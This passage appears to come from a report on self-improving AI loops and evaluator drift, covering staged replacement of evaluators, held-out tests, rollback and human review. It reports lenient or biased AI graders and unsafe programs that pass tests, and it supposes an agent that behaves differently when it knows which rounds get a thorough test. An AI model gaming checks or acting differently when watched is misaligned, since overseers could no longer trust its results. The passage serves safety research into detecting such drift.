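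Pu and colleagues collect several reports of this kind of failure. In one, graders became more permissive although the systems they graded had not become more capable. In another, a model's reviews of code became more favourable as the code got worse. In a third, one system set tasks and another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Systems that learn from each other can come to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is a poor substitute for correctness.

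The most developed attempt to get the benefits of both kinds of measure comes from Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. Their system improves agents and evaluators together, but in stages:

1. During a stage, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have marked.
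3. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher on that set.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades old agents when it needs them.

The last step deals with the lenient grader, because old and new versions both get the extra points. The third step limits how far the evaluators can drift. If the system tests evaluators on the whole fixed set, each replacement must do better on it. If it estimates their scores from a sample and each estimate is within 1 percentage point of the truth, a replacement could be up to 2 points worse than the old evaluator. Ten replacements based on fresh estimates could lose up to 20 points, so even this safeguard needs accurate measurement.

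On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the system's best agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks the search had not used, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. However, the system had gained both a code reviewer and the ability to improve it, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much improving the reviewer contributed. The case for revisable evaluators is stronger for writing scientific papers, where no benchmark exists. A separate panel of AI judges accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from the system's writers and 21.8 per cent from the baseline's.

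Iacob and colleagues also corrected a bias in some of their reviewers, which were too generous to papers written by AI. The researchers collected papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI authors. The method works as long as most of the collected papers deserved rejection.

The system can revise its measure, but the set of marked examples used to choose between evaluators is fixed. That set could also eventually become too easy to distinguish between evaluators, and someone would then have to collect harder examples. Still, an advantage of layering the measures is that the lower one can change often, because mistakes in it are easy to detect, while people concentrate on keeping the upper one accurate.

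### Ways to catch the errors

Held-out tests, which the system never uses while improving itself, can reveal when a loop has adapted to its usual tests. In the permissions experiments, they found three unsafe programs among the 48 that had passed everything else. Tests stop being held out once their results influence the next proposals, unless the loop restricts that feedback as REUSE does. They also miss whatever their designers didn't think of. Pu and colleagues' TeSearch searches for small but effective sets of tests. For one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9 per cent of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the project's existing tests, but still missed about 40 per cent. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged.

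More thorough evaluations can look for results that are correct but slow, security holes and other problems that a quick test misses. If a quick test takes 10 minutes and a thorough one takes 10 hours, running the thorough test in all 60 rounds of a loop would take 600 hours. Running the quick test every round and the thorough one every tenth round would take 70 hours, but a harmful change could survive up to nine rounds before the thorough test caught it. An agent that knew the schedule might also behave differently in the rounds with a thorough test. Choosing those rounds at random would make this harder, although Moser and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how fast drift can grow when a system adapts to the schedule.

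Rollback limits the damage once a test has found a problem. The permissions experiments show that the version a loop goes back to must pass the current tests, since it may have become unsafe after it last passed. If no saved version passes, the system should stop until one does. With rollback to retested versions, the programs still improved. The final ones were all correct and cost over 43 per cent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. But rollback restores only the software, so it can't recover data that an unsafe version has already leaked.

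Human judgement is the only answer that Moser and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem applies only to automatic tests. A person can notice a kind of harm that no test measures and change the test. But people make mistakes and can't examine everything. In the forest-cover experiment, each run produced up to 1,600 proposals, and reviewing them for half an hour each would take up to 800 hours. REUSE accepted about three changes per run, which a person could review in less than two hours. A strict automatic test can therefore leave few enough changes for people to examine each one properly, including its effects on things the test doesn't measure.
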